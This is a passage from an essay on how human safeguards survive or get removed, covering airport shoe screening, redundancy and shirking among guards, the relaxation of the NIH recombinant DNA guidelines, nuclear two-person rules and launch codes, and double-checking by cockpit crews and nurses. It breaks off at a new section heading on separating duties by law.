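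The limit on liquids complicates this account. It dates from the same month as the shoe rule and annoys the same people, so if only the political consequences mattered, both rules should have become easy to drop at about the same time. Yet the limit was still in force in September 2026, when *TSA weighs major change to frustrating airport security rule for some travelers* (Margolis, 2026) reported that the agency might allow full water bottles through some checkpoints. In 2025 Price told Fortune that the X-ray machines at most airports had trouble telling liquids apart. Officials seem to have wanted at least a plausible technical case before they acted.

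Noem still drew blame. CBS News' *Senate Democrat demands that TSA lift its "shoes-on" policy* reports that Duckworth called the change a "reckless act" in April 2026 and demanded that the TSA reverse it. She argued that the policy raised the risk of a terrorist getting a dangerous item onto a flight, so a higher risk was enough to bring blame. By then Noem had left office, which suggests that blame may also fail to protect a safeguard when an official expects to leave soon and doesn't worry much about a disaster years later. In September 2026, Yamat still described the requirement as over.

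The department's handling of the audit also resembles one of Weaver's strategies, keeping an awkward subject off the agenda. It restricted a key finding to 13 people, none of them TSA leaders, and the legal deadline passed without a response. Secrecy could also have had an honest purpose, since publishing a gap in screening would help attackers, but that doesn't explain why the department withheld the finding from the agency that had to close the gap.

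### Why useless safeguards survive too

Fear of blame preserves safeguards whether or not they work. Suppose there is a 1% chance of a shoe bombing during an official's term, and the rule that airline passengers take off their shoes at screening does nothing to reduce it. On an arbitrary scale, the official would suffer 20 units of blame for a bombing with the rule in force and 500 for one after removing it. Removing the rule raises the official's expected blame from 0.2 units to 5, although passengers are in no more danger.

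If the rule works perfectly, so that a bombing can happen only if the official removes it, the increase is 5 units. The official's reason to keep a perfect safeguard is therefore only about 4% stronger than the reason to keep a worthless one. The numbers are invented, but the result will be similar whenever the public blames the person who removed a rule far more than one who kept it.

A safeguard's survival is therefore poor evidence that it works. The law that created the TSA in November 2001 also required the reinforced cockpit doors that Schneier praises, and any official who proposed removing them would face the same accusation as Noem. Fear of blame also discourages officials from gathering better evidence. The most direct way to learn what a rule contributes is to suspend it at some airports and send in undercover testers, but an official who did this would be blamed for any attack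 during the trial.

### When the founding disaster recedes

If blame is all that protects a safeguard, the protection should weaken as people forget the disaster that led to it. In the example above, if the blame for removing the rule falls from 500 units to 100, the expected increase falls from 4.8 units to 0.8. The history of the shoe rule is consistent with this. Napolitano talked about ending it ten years after Reid's attempt but did not, and Noem ended it fourteen years after that. A single case can't show whether time made the difference or whether Noem was bolder. A new attack could also quickly restore the old fear.

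Defenders of the political view reply that groups with a stake in a safeguard don't fade in the same way. Auditors still earn fees from audit rules long after the fraud that prompted them, and pilots' unions have a lasting interest in keeping a second pilot in the cockpit. In their view, the shoe rule was vulnerable because hardly anyone's income depended on it.

The reply is persuasive where such groups exist, but they don't always form, as Patashnik and Zelizer warned in 2013. A safeguard can also last without them. The United States kept a four-person Board of Tea Experts, at about $500,000 a year, for almost a century, and the Food and Drug Administration took another 27 years to remove the remaining tea-tasting rules. The Dispatch column attributes this to institutional hurdles and public indifference. Few people were asking officials to abolish the board, even though hardly anyone would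 have blamed them for doing so.

A group with a stake in a safeguard may also defend the wrong part of it. PreCheck was worth more to its members when ordinary screening was slow and unpleasant, whether or not that screening caught anything. If they had campaigned to keep the shoe rule, they would have been defending the slow queue, with no particular reason to care whether the scanners could find a bomb.

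## The view that many costly safeguards deserve to go

If fear of blame can keep a useless safeguard in force for years, some safeguards that disappear should have gone sooner. On this more sceptical view, people often dismantle a check because they have learned that it prevents little or causes harm itself. Sceptics have to answer a classic defence of arrangements that look wasteful.

### Landau's defence of duplication

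Martin Landau, a political scientist, thought redundancy could make public agencies reliable, just as it makes airliners reliable. His 1969 article *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* opens with an emergency landing he experienced after a rudder fault. The pilot told him afterwards that other features of the aircraft had made up for the fault. Administrative reformers, however, wanted to remove overlap between agencies. Their ideal was an organisation whose units were "wholly compatible, precisely connected, fully determined, and, therefore, perfectly reliable."

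That ideal requires every unit to work. Acquisition Talk's *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable?* (2022) gives the example of a process with 100 steps, each of which succeeds 99% of the time. The whole process succeeds only 36.6% of the time. If each step had an independent backup of the same quality, a step would fail once in 10,000 attempts and the process would succeed about 99% of the time. Each further backup would add to the cost but cut a step's failure rate by another factor of 100. Landau relied on a result by the mathematician John von Neumann, who showed in 1956 that a machine could be more reliable than its parts.

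Duplication also helps an organisation notice its mistakes, because it provides a second result to compare with the first. Landau wrote, in a passage quoted in Acquisition Talk's *DoD’s attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (2021), that an organisation with only the "absolutely minimal number of parts" could not detect error at all.

The argument is sound if the backups fail independently and each works as hard as it would alone. Machine backups sometimes do fail independently, but people often make less effort when they know others are doing the same job.

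### How a backup can backfire

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, experts urged Congress to put more guards at American nuclear sites. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), the political scientist Scott Sagan gave three reasons why extra guards could make a site less secure.

A backup can fail for the same reason as the original, which is called common-cause failure. *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009) describes the first flight of the European rocket Ariane 5, whose guidance computer shut down when its software produced a number too big to handle. Control passed to an identical backup, which shut down milliseconds later for the same reason. In another case, the same maintenance staff serviced all three engines of an airliner and left the O-rings off the oil lines of each. Engineers try to avoid such failures by building the backup differently from the original. Experiments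 suggest that this helps, but less than full independence would.

An extra component can also destroy the ones it is meant to back up. Downer imagines an aircraft that can fly on one engine. Each engine has a one-in-ten chance of failing during a flight, and one failure in ten is an explosion that destroys the plane. The chance of losing the plane is about 2.8% with two engines and about 3.9% with four, because the two extra engines increase the risk of an explosion more than they reduce the risk of every engine stopping. Boeing used real figures in a similar analysis and concluded that its 777 was safer with two engines than with more.

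Sagan's second reason is shirking. Unlike a redundant machine part, a guard knows that other guards are on duty and may leave the work to them.

The third is that people who feel protected take greater risks. In extracts reproduced in Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)*, Sagan cites research finding that laws requiring childproof caps on aspirin bottles led to more poisonings, because parents stopped putting the bottles away. He also applies the idea to *Challenger*. On the night before the launch, four senior managers at Thiokol, the company responsible for the booster rockets, first supported a delay because of the cold. They changed their minds when a NASA official reminded them that each joint had a second O-ring, even though the cold had made both rings less resilient.

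Sagan presents this explanation as a rival to Vaughan's, which in his view doesn't explain why nobody pressed harder for a postponement. The two accounts seem compatible, since managers who had grown used to O-ring damage would have found a backup especially reassuring.

### The arithmetic of two checkers

Suppose a checker misses 10% of errors, and a second checker of equal skill then examines all the same work. An error gets through only if both miss it. If their misses are independent, the pair misses 10% of 10%, or 1%.

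If 30% of each checker's misses have a shared cause, such as a misleading form, that always makes both checkers miss the error, then both miss 3% of all errors for that reason. Each checker misses another 7% for unrelated reasons, and both miss the same error about 0.5% of the time (0.07 × 0.07). The pair therefore misses about 3.5% of errors, more than three times the result of the simple calculation.

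Shirking does similar damage. If each checker relaxes because the other is there, and misses 20% of errors instead of 10%, an independent pair misses 4%. If they also share 30% of their misses, the pair misses about 8%. Adding the second checker was supposed to stop 90 of every 100 errors that used to get through, but now it stops only about 20. With that overlap, the pair does worse than one careful checker once each of them misses more than about 24%.

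These sums assume that the person being checked stays equally careful, that all errors matter equally, and that false alarms are harmless. If that person grows careless and makes a quarter more errors, the remaining benefit of the 8% pair disappears. The 30% and 20% figures are illustrative, so the calculation shows how a second check could become nearly worthless but not how often that happens. Hospital double-checks and the rule that two people stay in an airliner's cockpit provide some evidence on how often it does.

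In *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, a reply to Sagan, Bunn (2004) mainly pointed out the lack of measurements. In one of Sagan's models, a lone guard is 75% effective, and each additional guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. If one effective guard is enough to stop an attack, protection peaks at 84% with two guards and falls to zero with six. Bunn changed one assumption, so that each additional guard lowered everyone's effectiveness by 15% of its current level. Protection then peaks at about 92% with five guards and never collapses. With a 5% reduction, it climbs to nearly 100% and stays there well beyond 15 guards.

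Nobody had published data showing which curve was right. Adding guards might even make each guard more effective, because some guards said they would probably run from an attack they had no hope of defeating. A larger force also has enough people to apply a two-person rule to critical tasks. Sagan had shown that more protection can backfire, and Bunn accepted that. But someone who wants to remove a safeguard has to find out what it does, and neither had shown that any particular site should have fewer guards.

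### Rules for a danger that didn't appear

In the early 1970s biologists developed recombinant DNA techniques, which let them splice DNA from one species into the cells of another. Much of the work used *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut, and some researchers feared that an added gene could make it cause an epidemic. They called for a voluntary pause on certain experiments. In February 1975 a conference at Asilomar, California, recommended going ahead with most of the research under containment.

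The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of recombinant DNA research, issued strict guidelines in June 1976. Talbot's *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* describes four levels of physical containment. The lowest matched an ordinary hospital laboratory, and the highest required scientists to work through glove ports in airtight cabinets. The guidelines also required biological containment, using strains unlikely to survive outside the laboratory, and banned some experiments. At first they bound only researchers with NIH funding, but other federal agencies adopted them and most companies complied voluntarily.

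Fredrickson, the NIH's director at the time, writes in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that the rules clearly needed revision within six months. The molecular biologists who drafted them had taken too little advice from infection experts, who knew how unlikely the laboratory strain, K-12, was to cause an epidemic. In June 1977, participants at a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, reached a consensus that added DNA could not turn K-12 into a pathogen. But the NIH had included no procedure for changing the guidelines, so they stayed almost unchanged for two and a half years.

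The first major revision came in December 1978, after public hearings. It lowered containment requirements for most experiments, exempted those that seemed least hazardous, and created a procedure for further changes, including eventual abolition. Anyone could propose a change, which the NIH published for comment before an advisory committee debated it in public.

According to Johnson's *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (1982), in January 1980 the NIH lowered physical containment for some experiments with K-12, the strain used in about 80% of studies, and let many researchers notify a local committee instead of the NIH. It relaxed containment again in November, and in July 1981 it exempted K-12 research from the guidelines.

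By then, the biologists Allan Campbell and David Baltimore had proposed making the guidelines voluntary and dropping all penalties. A working group disagreed. In February 1982 the advisory committee voted 17 to 3 for a version that stayed mandatory for institutions with NIH funding and required prior review of certain experiments. The NIH adopted it that April. Talbot reported in 1983 that thousands of laboratories had produced millions of recombinant clones over ten years and that nobody had demonstrated an actual hazard.

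The NIH paid for experiments on the risks, but it settled its formal plan for them only in September 1979, after the first major relaxation. The best-known experiment had begun earlier. It exposed animals to weakened bacteria carrying DNA from a tumour virus, and went ahead after opponents failed to stop it in *Mack v. Califano* (1978). Grist, an environmental magazine, draws on the work of the historian Susan Wright to argue that politics shaped the experiment's design. In a meeting transcript, one scientist conceded that testing known pathogens would make more sense scientifically but would be a political mistake, and another called the exercise "molecular politics, not molecular biology." Even the weakened bacteria gave some animals tumours, according to Grist, yet the NIH announced in 1979 that the research was perfectly safe.

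If that account is right, the NIH overstated one result. But the relaxation didn't rest on that experiment alone, and later experience has supported it. The National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* notes that three decades of research had not accidentally produced a new epidemic pathogen.

### When removal is justified

The guidelines suggest several conditions for removing a safeguard responsibly. The first is that the hazard be specific enough to test. "Genetic engineering may be dangerous" is too vague, but experts could investigate whether K-12 could become an epidemic pathogen. When they concluded that it could not, they had a reason to relax the rules, but only for K-12.

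The evidence should also arrive while the safeguard is still in force, because otherwise removing it becomes a test on the public. The NIH only partly met this condition. Its formal research programme started late, but the Falmouth workshop took place a year and a half before the first relaxation.

Costly safeguards should be removed in reversible steps. The NIH lowered containment for E. coli K-12 before exempting it, and could have tightened the rules again through its revision procedure. But restoring the old rules would not contain a microbe that had already spread, so small steps help most when trouble would show up early and on a small scale.

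Small steps are not enough by themselves to make relaxing a safeguard safe. The greasing interval for the MD-80's jackscrew also grew in reversible stages, but nobody was tracking the wear. An outside observer may be unable to tell a careful relaxation from a slow drift towards an accident.

Finally, whoever decides to remove a safeguard should not be the one who benefits from its removal. The biochemist Erwin Chargaff objected from the start that the NIH funded most of the research it was regulating. The 1978 revision reduced this conflict of interest but did not end it. The advisory committee grew to 25 voting members, at least six of whom had to know about fields such as law, public attitudes or the environment, and the health secretary took over appointing them from the NIH's director. According to the National Library of Medicine, Fredrickson doubted at first that lay members could assess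 the science, but came to value them for easing the political tension.

The end of the shoes-off rule at American airports does worse by these standards, because Noem dropped it nationwide at once and the department withheld a key audit finding from the TSA.

### What a quiet record can prove

The main objection to this view is that, for rare catastrophes, years without an accident are weak evidence that a safeguard is unnecessary. Suppose removing a safeguard saves $10 million a year, and the disaster it guards against would cost $100 billion. Removing it saves money on average only if doing so raises the yearly chance of disaster by less than one in 10,000. Establishing that with 95% confidence from an accident-free record alone would take about 30,000 years without the safeguard. The crew that skipped its checks for a year faced the same problem on a smaller scale.

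Even a large number of harmless clones is limited evidence of safety. If laboratories make a million clones without harm, the true rate of harm could still plausibly be as high as three in a million. The clones also weren't a fair sample, because the guidelines had banned or discouraged the experiments that worried people most. Many were made under containment, so their safety record can't show what would have happened without it.

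So the case for relaxing the rules needed evidence other than the absence of accidents. Experts knew how K-12 behaves, which gave them reason to expect no epidemic even if it escaped. Deliberate tests can also provide evidence. Bunn proposed using mock attacks on nuclear sites to learn how the size of a guard force affects its performance, because real attacks are too rare to study. These exercises are biased, however, because guards know when a test is under way and are less likely to shirk than on an ordinary night.

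The objection goes too far if it keeps every rule until its hazard is known to be zero, because such rules would last for ever. A record without accidents can't prove that a safeguard works or that it is useless. Fredrickson thought that "uncertainty of risk" was "a compelling reason for caution" at the start, but he also wanted guidelines that could disappear once they were no longer needed. The sensible course is to remove protection only where the evidence supports it. The National Academies observed that the alleged hazards of laboratory work had not materialised and that most experiments could by then proceed at the lowest containment level, but that experience did not settle the risk of deliberately releasing novel organisms into the environment.

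## Whether a second person adds protection

A second person can catch a colleague's mistake or refuse to help a colleague do harm. Evidence for one is weak evidence for the other. A nurse who only glances at a label may miss a wrong dose but would still be hard to recruit into poisoning a patient. The two-person rules for nuclear weapons were aimed mainly at deliberate misuse, and they have lasted since the late 1950s.

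### Two keys and five crews

Launching an American land-based missile normally takes at least four officers. Knight-Boyle, in *All the King's Weapons* (2025), describes squadrons of 50 missiles, each with five underground crews of two officers. When an order arrives, a crew opens a locked safe, takes out a card and compares its codes with those in the order. The officers enter the number of the war plan, unlock the missiles with a code that came with the order, and turn their keys together at the set time. This counts as one vote, and the missiles launch once two crews have voted.

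The rule doesn't rely on the officers' good behaviour. Wellerstein (2018) notes in *Two-man rule* that the two switches in the silos of the older Titan II missile were too far apart for one person to turn both at once.

Requiring two people makes a rogue launch harder, but it also gives a lawful order more ways to fail. Peter Feaver, a political scientist, called this the always/never dilemma, because the weapons should always launch on a legitimate order and never without one. The voting system addresses both requirements. Either officer can block their crew's vote, but the launch can go ahead even if three of the five crews refuse. If each crew independently had a one in ten chance of failing to vote, at least four would fail, stopping the launch, only about once in 2,200 orders. The one in ten is invented, but the example shows how a designer can require two people at each post without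 making the whole system depend on any one pair.

*Pressing the Button* (Lewis and Tertrais, 2019) reports that every nuclear-armed state except North Korea, about which little is known, claims to require two people at some points in the process.

The best-known case in which a colleague's consent mattered occurred aboard the Soviet submarine B-59 during the Cuban missile crisis. Ross Anderson's textbook chapter *Nuclear Command and Control* recounts how American ships dropped practice depth charges near the submarine on 27 October 1962. The captain believed that war had begun and wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo, but he needed the agreement of all three senior officers on board, and one of them, Vasily Arkhipov, refused. The rule allowed Arkhipov to stop a captain who was mistaken rather than mad or disloyal.

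### Watching each other at work

Far more people handle nuclear weapons in maintenance than in launch centres. For maintenance work, the U.S. Air Force designates "no-lone zones", where nobody may be alone with a weapon or a critical part. Under its 2013 instruction, a violation occurred as soon as a lone person had the opportunity to tamper, even if they touched nothing. This makes the rule easier to enforce because an inspector doesn't have to prove intent or find damage.

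An older U.S. Air Force version of the rule also allowed for ordinary work by letting a technician go briefly out of sight if there was no chance to do anything wrong. An emergency that threatened people or the weapon could justify breaking the rule, but a war exercise could not, according to The President and the Bomb's *USAF, Air Force Instruction 91-104 (Two-Person Concept)*. Crews hold exercises far more often than they face emergencies, so this removed an obvious excuse for breaking the rule.

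Having several people check for mistakes, however, failed badly in 2007, when airmen at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota mistakenly loaded six missiles with live nuclear warheads onto a bomber. If five people each miss an error one time in ten, independently, all five miss it only once in 100,000 times. But in Anderson's account, the handlers in the storage area worked from an outdated schedule. The ground crew started moving missiles before the inspection had finished, and didn't look through the glass portholes that would have shown which warheads were real. A driver called in the identification numbers, but nobody at the control centre checked them. Finally, the navigator didn't look at the wing that carried the live missiles.

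The bomber flew to Louisiana and stood unguarded for nine hours before anyone noticed the warheads, which by then had been missing for 36 hours. The airmen had replaced the official procedure with an informal checklist, so they had bypassed the safeguard as well as relied on one another.

After this failure of shared checking, the Air Force moved partly towards undivided responsibility. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the service rewrote its maintenance rules the following January, and that one change had a single person both account for the munitions and act as their custodian.

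Two officers in a launch centre may not be independent of each other either. In 2014, investigators found that 34 missile officers had been cheating on their monthly proficiency exams, and the Air Force eventually decertified 92, according to NTI's *Cheating, Drugs, and the Nuclear Codes*. Officers who share exam answers may have the same gaps in knowledge. They have also practised covering for one another, which is a worse problem if the two-person rule is meant to stop misconduct.

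### Locks that the Joint Chiefs didn't want

Fred Iklé, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, studied the danger of unauthorised detonation in the 1950s, when a single airman might have access to a weapon. By his own account, excerpted in Isegoria's *Nuclear Explosion* (2005), he recommended that two people always control critical equipment and that engineers add coded locks. In his October 1958 memorandum, he also proposed more sensors to keep a warhead from firing in the wrong conditions, according to Wellerstein and Kelly's catalogue of nuclear documents (2018).

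Iklé recalled that General Curtis LeMay ordered the Air Force to adopt every recommendation. The two-person rule spread quickly, and the encyclopedia entry *Nuclear War, Prevention of Accidental* dates it to the late 1950s. The locks took much longer, so Iklé probably remembered that part too favorably.

A permissive action link is a lock inside a nuclear weapon that keeps it from arming until someone enters the right code. Members of Congress became interested in the idea after touring NATO bases in late 1960. At a German airfield, they found a fully armed aircraft with a foreign pilot in the cockpit and one young American sentry on the tarmac. The sentry said he would shoot the pilot if the plane took off without permission, and Harold Agnew, a weapons scientist with the group, told him to shoot the bomb instead.

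In June 1962 President Kennedy issued *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160*, which ordered locks for all nuclear weapons assigned to NATO commands, whether American or allied forces held them. The order came four months before the Cuban missile crisis, though Anderson's chapter treats it as a response to the crisis.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the US armed services, accepted locks for some weapons in Europe but resisted them for weapons that stayed in American hands. Their chairman, General Lyman Lemnitzer, argued at a closed hearing of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1962) that badly planned locks could disarm the United States. If an explosion destroyed a headquarters or cut communications, American troops might be left with weapons that nobody could unlock.

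This worry was reasonable at the time, because the committee had found one base that relied on commercial and local telephone lines to reach the NATO commander in Paris. Its chairman, Chet Holifield, who had promoted the locks, also objected to putting them on weapons aboard American ships, where he saw no danger of foreign seizure and thought locks would only cause delay. Rizzuto reports in *Permissive link for Minuteman* that a year later the Pentagon was still waiting for a feasibility report before deciding on locks for Minuteman, its main land-based missile.

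People still disagree about whom the locks were meant to stop. Bellovin (2004), in *The secret code is 00000000*, argues that they were designed for weapons that allies or invading troops might seize, and had nothing to do with American launch officers. Anderson replies, in effect, that this was how officials justified the policy to Congress, while fear of a rogue American commander topped the list drawn up by Kennedy's science adviser. Both may be right, since the same lock can stop a thief or a desperate officer. But the political presentation mattered, because generals would more readily accept a control on foreigners than one that implied distrust of their own men.

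### The code that may have been all zeros

In 2004 Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, alleged that the Air Force had kept the missiles' unlock code at eight zeros until 1977 because it cared more about launching quickly than about preventing an unauthorised launch. The Air Force denied this, telling Congress that a code of eight zeros "has never been used to enable" a Minuteman missile, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014).

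Blair (2015) responded by citing the Air Force's own manuals. A technical manual in force in 1973 shows a panel with eight thumbwheels, normally set to 00000000. The launch checklist included a step for turning the switch that sent the code, but none for entering a different code. The March 1978 checklist included that step. Blair concluded that the zeros stayed in place during a launch, and said that thousands of former crew members could confirm this.

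Bellovin points out that Blair's original note confused the permissive action link, which sits inside the warhead, with the Minuteman panel, which controlled the missile. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996) makes the same distinction. The correction changes the device's name, but doesn't answer the charge that crews could unlock their missiles without outside permission.

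A declassified history by Strategic Air Command, which ran the missile force, is more useful here than the argument over whether the enabling code was all zeros. Blair quotes its description of a 1977 programme that removed the code from the launch centres, so that crews would have to receive it with a launch order. Before then, the code had been in the launch centre. Whatever its digits were, it could not have stopped two officers who already had it, so protection against an unauthorised launch by the crew came almost entirely from the two-person rule.

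The change came about because Strategic Air Command wanted to save money by using fewer crews. The remaining crews would be on duty more often, so it decided to let one officer sleep while the other kept watch. According to Blair, crews had long been sleeping on duty anyway, in plain violation of the two-person rule. The new code compensated for relaxing that rule. The erosion view accounts for the pressure to save money but not for the result, because the command permitted what crews were already doing and also ended up with a stronger technical barrier than the one it replaced.

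### Why no second person binds the president

The two-person rule does not apply to the US president, who can order the use of nuclear weapons without anyone's approval and has no legal duty to consult anyone first. Launch officers have to trust that an authenticated order is lawful, because they sit underground and don't know why it was given.

In *The President and the Bomb*, Wellerstein (2016) traces the president's sole authority over nuclear weapons to a struggle between civilians and soldiers. On 10 August 1945, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki, President Truman ordered that no more atomic bombs be dropped without his express permission. In 1948 he explained that he didn't want "some dashing lieutenant colonel" to decide when to drop one. A policy paper adopted that September left the decision to the president. Sole authority began as a restraint, but in the Cold War its main justification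 became speed, because a president warned of incoming missiles might have less than ten minutes to respond.

Lewis and Tertrais explain the apparent contradiction by separating authority from ability. The president has the authority to order a launch but can't physically carry one out, and the officers who can carry it out lack that authority. Requiring two of them to act makes it more likely that the weapons will fire only when the president orders it. The rule thus protects the president's control, so the person with the most power to abolish it has a strong reason to keep it, while the crews who bear its burden can't repeal it. This probably explains much of why the rule has lasted so long.

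Eisenhower authorised some commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons if they came under attack and couldn't reach him. Later presidents withdrew these permissions as communications and warning systems improved, and the last formal one appears to have ended in 1992. Robert Kehler, a former head of US Strategic Command, told Knight-Boyle that officials had gradually recognised that "the risks outweighed the benefits". Central control posed less risk to deterrence once messages could get through, which is the opposite of Lemnitzer's situation in 1962.

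It is unclear whether a second official could also check the president. Kehler said that commanders would question an order that came without a crisis, and that they must refuse an illegal one. But Wellerstein doubts that officers drilled to carry out orders swiftly would refuse. Major Harold Hering lost his job after asking in 1973 how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. In 1974 James Schlesinger, the defence secretary, reportedly told the military to check any nuclear order from President Nixon with him or Henry Kissinger. Knight-Boyle accepts the story, while Wellerstein finds it dubious. Even if it is true, Schlesinger had no legal power to block such an order.

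The usual objection to a formal second vote is that the other official might be dead, unreachable or opposed, and that an enemy might count on this happening. Lewis and Tertrais found no evidence that adversaries take countries that decide collectively less seriously. They propose requiring the president to consult three senior officials when time allows, without giving any of them a veto. Consultation would make a hasty mistake less likely but would not stop a president who had already decided.

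### Administrators at the NSA

In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor who worked as a system administrator for the National Security Agency (NSA), copied a large number of secret documents and gave them to journalists. That June the agency's director, General Keith Alexander, told Congress that the NSA would introduce a two-person rule for its roughly 1,000 system administrators. He later said he planned to cut their number by about 90% and automate most of their work.

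The reasoning is similar to that for a launch centre. An administrator needs wide access to do the job, so the agency can't take it away, but it can require a colleague to take part when someone copies sensitive data. The details of that requirement matter because colleagues may help a leaker without meaning to. An NSA memo from 2014 reported that a civilian employee had let Snowden use his credentials. Snowden denied tricking colleagues out of their passwords.

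Little is publicly known about how the rule fared. A Pentagon audit completed in 2016 found that the NSA had not fully installed the technology to monitor administrators, nor effectively reduced the number of people with privileged access. In 2018 the agency's inspector general reported that it had not properly implemented two-person access controls at data centres and equipment rooms. Those controls govern entry to rooms, so we can't tell from this finding what happened to the rule on copying data. Still, the NSA had ample money and a strong motive, and five years after the Snowden leak it was struggling to apply the same basic idea. It had to fit its rule around thousands of daily tasks, unlike the missile crews' rule, which was built into the position of the keys.

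### A flight attendant in the cockpit

On 24 March 2015, the captain of Germanwings Flight 9525 from Barcelona to Düsseldorf left the cockpit. The co-pilot, Andreas Lubitz, locked the door and flew the aircraft into the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. The captain could not get back in because the door had been reinforced after September 2001 to keep hijackers out.

Three days after the Germanwings crash, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) recommended that two crew members, at least one of them a pilot, stay in the cockpit at all times. When a pilot left to use the toilet, a flight attendant would take the empty place, as US airlines already required. The attendant didn't have to know how to fly, because a second person in the cockpit could have opened the door during the ten-minute descent.

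In 2016 EASA relaxed the recommendation and let airlines decide after a risk assessment covering how they screened pilots, how they supported those with psychological problems, and whether the extra person created security risks. Lufthansa, the parent company of Germanwings, dropped the rule in 2017. It argued that the rule had not made flights safer and might introduce new dangers, because the door stayed open longer and opened at more predictable times. The German pilots' union also opposed the rule. Airlines vet flight attendants less thoroughly than pilots, and each change of places let another person into the cockpit.

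These objections are serious, but nobody could measure either side of the trade-off. Deliberate crashes by airline pilots are so rare that a few years without one proves nothing. A second person can't stop every attempt. US investigators attributed the 1999 crash of EgyptAir Flight 990 to the relief first officer's actions at the controls, a finding Egyptian officials disputed. The captain had returned to the cockpit before the plane crashed. An attendant would have even less chance against a pilot who acted during the final approach, seconds from the ground.

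Fear of blame kept the American shoe rule in place for almost nineteen years, but the two-person cockpit rule lost its official backing in little more than one. Part of the reason may be that EASA let airlines decide whether to keep it, which is one of the ways of avoiding blame that Weaver described. Regulators could also point to European rules adopted in 2018 as a substitute. These required airlines to assess pilots psychologically before hiring them and to give them access to a support programme. They address the pilot's state of mind, while an attendant in the cockpit could only interrupt an attempt to crash the plane.

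### Keeping the second pilot

The requirement for two pilots has lasted much better, even though a second pilot costs far more than a few minutes of an attendant's time. Airbus and Dassault have worked on aircraft that one pilot could fly during the cruise while the other rested. Airlines could then carry two pilots on long flights instead of three or four. The manufacturers argue that better automation would help the lone pilot and take over in an emergency.

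EASA commissioned research on letting one pilot fly alone while a colleague rests, and published the results in 2025. The researchers could not show that, with existing cockpit designs, such flights would be as safe as current ones. The lone pilot might fall asleep or become incapacitated, and a colleague woken in an emergency would need time to become alert. Nobody would cross-check the pilot's actions in the meantime. Toilet breaks were also a problem. EASA turned its attention to how new cockpit technology could help two-pilot crews.

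Pilots' unions campaigned hard against reduced crews, as the political view would predict. But they had lost a similar fight over the third crew member, the flight engineer. In 1981 a US presidential task force concluded that two people could safely fly the new generation of airliners, and the engineer's seat gradually disappeared. So organised support is not enough by itself to preserve a crew position. Automatic systems had taken over the engineer's main tasks, while the second pilot still does a large share of the work.

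A co-pilot flies, handles the radio and runs checklists, so removing one leaves work undone on every flight. That may be the most important difference from the flight attendant, who stands in the cockpit for five minutes with no task except to be there. Safeguards that also do everyday work are harder to remove, because people notice immediately when they are gone.

### Nurses who check the same dose

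Hospitals provide better measurements because medication errors are common enough to count. Many hospitals require two nurses to check a child's medicine before giving it. In an independent check, each nurse works out the details alone, and then they compare results. In a primed check, one nurse tells the other what to expect, for example by reading out the dose and asking for agreement.

*Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (Westbrook et al., 2021) reports on 298 nurses who gave 5,140 doses to 1,523 patients on nine wards of a children's hospital. Observers recorded how the nurses checked each dose. A reviewer who didn't know how the dose had been checked then compared what the patient had received with the medical record.

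Hospital policy required a double-check for 3,563 of the doses. Nurses did an independent check for only 36 of them (1%), although a count of signatures would have shown excellent compliance. They did a primed check for 92.5%, and an incomplete check or none for the remaining 6.5%.

Where the double-check was compulsory, it made no clear difference to the odds of an error. The odds were 11% lower with the check, but the margin of uncertainty ran from 35% lower to 21% higher. The potential severity of errors didn't clearly fall either. Each check took an average of 6.4 minutes, or about 107 hours for every 1,000 doses.

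Nurses also chose to double-check 416 of the 1,577 doses for which the policy didn't require it. The odds of an error were 29% lower with these voluntary checks, a statistically significant difference. Perhaps people pay more attention when they ask for help because they are unsure. But nurses who volunteer for extra checks may also be more careful in general, and the study can't separate these explanations. The study also can't show whether independent checks work, because it included only 36 of them, which is far too few.

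The wider evidence is thin as well. Koyama and colleagues (2020), in *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, found 13 studies and rated only three as good quality. One of those three linked double-checking to fewer errors, one found no link, and one reported only how often staff followed the rule. None of the 13 measured whether patients came to less harm. Hospitals have required double-checking for decades without finding out whether it does any good as their staff actually perform it. This evidence does not show that a second nurse is useless.

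Primed checks create the shared misses that weakened the pair of checkers in the earlier calculation. Computers can also cause shared misses in a flight crew. Mosier and colleagues (2001), in *Aircrews and Automation Bias*, tested professional pilots in a simulator to see whether a second crew member reduced over-reliance on automation. Pilots can miss a problem because no automatic system warns them of it, or follow an automatic instruction that other instruments contradict. Crews of two made such errors about as often as pilots working alone. A second pilot can see the contrary evidence and still assume, like the first, that the system is right. A simulator can't reproduce every pressure of a real flight, but the finding suggests that requiring two people to confirm a machine's output, as EU law does for some biometric identifications, may add little protection.

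### Mistakes and misuse

Measured evidence gives little support for using routine second checks to catch mistakes. The case for using them as a barrier to deliberate misuse is stronger, but it rests on how they work and on a few incidents rather than on measured rates.

There is good reason to expect a second person to protect better against deliberate wrongdoing than against mistakes. A confusing label can easily mislead two nurses in the same way, but two colleagues are much less likely to form the same criminal plan by chance. A person who needs help must also reveal the plan to someone who may report it. A barrier that requires two people to each turn a key holds even if neither is paying much attention, whereas a second check of a label helps only if the checker reads it.

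This advantage shrinks when the second person only approves a request, but even a rather careless check can prevent most thefts. Suppose an agency has 1,000 administrators, each with a one in 1,000 chance of trying to steal data in a given year. If they can act alone and always succeed, the agency will suffer one theft a year on average. If each needs a colleague's approval, and colleagues approve one malicious request in five without reading it but stop the rest, the average will fall to one theft every five years.

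A real thief would do better than this, because they can choose the colleague least likely to read the request. If that colleague approves nine requests in ten unread, the average rises to almost one theft a year again. Assigning the approver at random would remove that choice, but requests would wait longer when the assigned person is busy.

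## Whether law can keep duties separate

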